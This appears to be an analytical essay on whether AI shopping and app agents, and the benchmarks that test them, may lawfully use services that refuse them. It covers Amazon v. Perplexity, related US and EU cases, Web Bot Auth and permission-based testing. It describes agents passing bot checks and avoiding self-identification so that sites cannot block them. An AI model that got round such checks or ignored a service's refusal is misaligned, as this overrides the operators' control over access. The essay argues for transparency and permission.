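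The second argument is too broad if its premise is that every check is a refusal of agents. Some checks run in the background and require no response from the visitor. An agent that openly identifies itself and passes such a check hasn't deceived anyone.

Zillow's check is different because it asks visitors to confirm that they are human, which an agent cannot do truthfully. The pop-up that Amazon began showing to users of Meta's agent Muse in September 2026 is more explicit. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), it states that continued access by an unauthorised AI agent violates Amazon's conditions of use. An agent should stop in both cases, even if its user wants it to continue.

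A person who completes a bot check before handing over to an agent is truthfully confirming that they are human. That may satisfy a company that wants to know whether its customer is present, but not one that objects to the agent taking over afterwards.

### Can a user's consent replace the service's?

Users can let an agent use their accounts and spend their money, but they can't consent for the company that runs the app or for the friends whose messages the agent may read.

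A US federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, made a similar distinction in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures combined people's social networks on one page and, with its users' permission, had promotional messages sent through Facebook. The court held the company liable under computer-access law because it continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court compared this to a bank keeping someone out of its building even though a friend had lent them the key to a safe-deposit box so they could borrow jewellery.

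Amazon makes a comparable argument about shopping agents. Its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson, whom Constantin quotes, says that companies that offer to buy from other businesses for customers should operate openly and respect those businesses' decisions about whether to take part. She compares agents to food-delivery apps, which take orders for restaurants.

The comparison fits Meta better than it fits Meta's users. Meta offers Muse to the public, as a delivery app offers restaurants' meals, but a customer who uses Muse for one purchase is more like someone who sends an assistant to the shop. Amazon also has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells its own agentic AI products. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that Perplexity, whose agent Amazon has also tried to keep out, says Amazon wants to protect its advertising and upselling.

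User consent is an even weaker justification for a benchmark. *ClawBench* tells each agent that it is working for a user who owns the accounts and has given full permission. But the user is invented, so there is no customer whose wishes could outweigh the company's. The researchers have to justify the test by its value to the public, and explain why a simulated app or a service that agreed to be tested wouldn't have been enough.

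### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an agent called the Assistant that can shop on websites. It takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's store. Amazon's central complaint was that the Assistant didn't identify itself in a way that let Amazon block it.

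Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney relied on *Power Ventures* to grant a preliminary injunction, which barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction during the appeal.

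On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls it the first federal appeals court to consider how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to AI agents.

The opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (available on FindLaw) depends on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. The judges concluded that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity did. In the judges' view, the law applies to a person or company, and the Assistant is a tool that helped the user enter the site. Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent instructions but never connected directly to Amazon's.

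The judges also considered that Amazon's interpretation could have exposed ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access, because the Act is mainly a criminal law. Courts resolve real ambiguity in criminal laws in the defendant's favour. EFF, which had filed a brief supporting Perplexity, welcomed the result and agreed that users operate the tool.

Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

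The decision is narrow. The judges didn't decide whether Amazon had authorised the access, or whether Amazon's costs met the Act's requirement of at least $5,000 in losses. They also left open claims for torts (civil wrongs such as trespass). They said a company with more control over its agent might be the one gaining access, and added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

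Constantin reports that on September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relied on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The courts could therefore still rule against Perplexity on grounds that the August decision didn't address. The evening before the filing, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service.

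Users may face claims too. In comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could sue them under the Act or other laws. He thinks it would be harmful if people had to check whether they had permission before visiting each site, but he also sees why the law might support a company that has clearly refused permission.

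A laboratory can't simply rely on Perplexity's defence. *ClawBench* ran the browsers in its own test system and supplied the accounts, with no outside customer involved. On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the laboratory would probably be the user, and therefore the one that accessed the site. Whether that access was lawful would depend on other cases.

### When researchers break terms of use

*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) is the closest US precedent for academic testers. Two computer scientists, Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, planned to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating false profiles of employers and job seekers, which the sites' terms prohibited. A federal court in Washington, DC, ruled that breaking a public website's terms in this way wasn't a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The ruling came from a trial court, so it doesn't bind other courts.

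The Supreme Court interpreted another part of the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because the Act covers entering parts of a system that are off limits, not misusing information from parts that are open. It didn't settle whether a written policy is enough to make part of a system off limits or whether a technical barrier is needed. The decision is therefore less reassuring for a tester whose agent has got past a bot check than for one whose agent has only broken a written rule.

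*hiQ v. LinkedIn* shows why testers also need to consider contracts. The analytics company hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that this probably wasn't unauthorised access, because anyone could view the pages without logging in. But later that year a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and an order to stop scraping.

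Most tasks people want agents to do in apps require an account, so testers usually have to accept terms. An agent that ticks "I agree" during sign-up probably binds the laboratory that runs it. A company may have trouble proving much financial loss from a few test runs, but it can close the account or seek a court order to stop the tests. If the company sends a written demand to stop and the laboratory continues, the facts would be closer to those of *Power Ventures*.

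Given these cases, a criminal conviction in the United States for an honest, small-scale test looks unlikely. But the cases don't give researchers a right to use a private service, and the risk increases if the company has refused access or put up a barrier.

### The position in the European Union

Terms of use can also restrict automation in the European Union. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), Ryanair objected to a comparison site that took flight data from its website, where users had to tick a box to accept the terms. The EU's Court of Justice held that the Database Directive didn't prevent Ryanair from limiting use of its database by contract if neither copyright nor the special EU database right protected it. National law still determines whether such a contract is valid.

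EU law gives some researchers a right of access that US law doesn't. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms must let qualifying researchers use publicly accessible data to study systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public health. In December 2025, the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including obstacles to researchers' access such as terms that banned scraping.

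This right wouldn't cover most agent benchmarks. It applies to public data and systemic risks, while a typical agent test involves logging in and trying to buy something. A study of how agents spread false information on a large social network might be more likely to qualify, but it would still need to use public data.

### Permitted ways to test

Some services, such as PayPal and eBay, already provide test accounts in "sandboxes", separate systems where developers can try out transactions without real money or goods. The companies maintain these systems, so testing there avoids most of the harm of a live test. But developers mainly use sandboxes to connect their own software to the service, and an agent may not see the screens, advertisements or security checks that customers see.

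A laboratory could instead ask a company for permission to use its ordinary service. An agreement could cover the accounts, the number of runs and which actions the company will reverse. Meta's deals with Walmart and other retailers show that companies will admit agents when they see a benefit, but these deals are commercial and cover one company's product. *ClawBench* doesn't mention an agreement with any of its 144 services.

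Official interfaces let an agent request an action directly instead of working through the screen. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025, initially for purchases from US sellers on Etsy. Android's AppFunctions lets developers offer selected app functions to assistants. These interfaces let companies control what an agent can do. A test that uses such an interface measures how well the agent chooses and requests actions, but gives little evidence of whether it can find its way around the app.

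An agent can also prove who operates it. With Web Bot Auth, the operator creates two linked cryptographic keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. The agent signs its web requests with the private key, and the site checks each signature against the published one. A program that only copies the agent's name can't produce a valid signature.

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests since 2025, and Cloudflare and Amazon's cloud business have added support for the method. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, set up a working group on it that year. Chen, Chen and Karray's experiment with real and imitation fetchers suggests that proof of identity can help. But a university laboratory could sign every request correctly without any site recognising its name.

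Signing its requests also makes an agent easier to block. Amazon found Perplexity's Assistant hard to block because the agent did not identify itself. Companies that want agents to identify themselves will have to give at least some of those agents access, or developers will have little reason to comply.

Web Bot Auth is less useful for phone apps than for websites, because when an agent taps a button, the app sends the request to its company's server and the agent has no web request to sign. ByteDance's permission protocol comes closer to what phone testers need, but so far it covers only ByteDance's own Doubao assistant.

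### Testing only willing services

If testers use only services that give permission, the success rate has selection bias. Suppose people want an agent to do 100 tasks, 60 of them on services that give permission, and the agent completes 45 of those 60, or 75%. If its results on the other 40 are unknown, its overall success rate could be anywhere from 45% to 85%.

Testers can use published policies to narrow that range without sending agents to services that don't want them. Suppose 25 of the missing tasks are on services that openly refuse customers' agents, as eBay does with "buy-for-me" agents. An agent that respects refusals will complete none of those tasks, so testers can count them as blocked. That leaves 15 tasks unknown and puts overall success between 45% and 60%.

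A company's policy can show whether a task is permitted only if it applies to the agent being tested. Many companies have no clear policy, and a company may refuse a laboratory's request to run tests but still allow its customers to use agents. In these cases, testers should record it as unknown whether the task is permitted.

Special access can also make the 75% too high. A company may switch off its bot checks for approved test accounts or suggest tasks that its app handles well. The results would then measure reachable success under unusually good conditions. Testers can limit this problem by choosing the tasks before they contact companies and by asking for the same checks that a customer's agent would face. They should also publish which companies they asked, which refused or didn't reply, and what conditions the others set.
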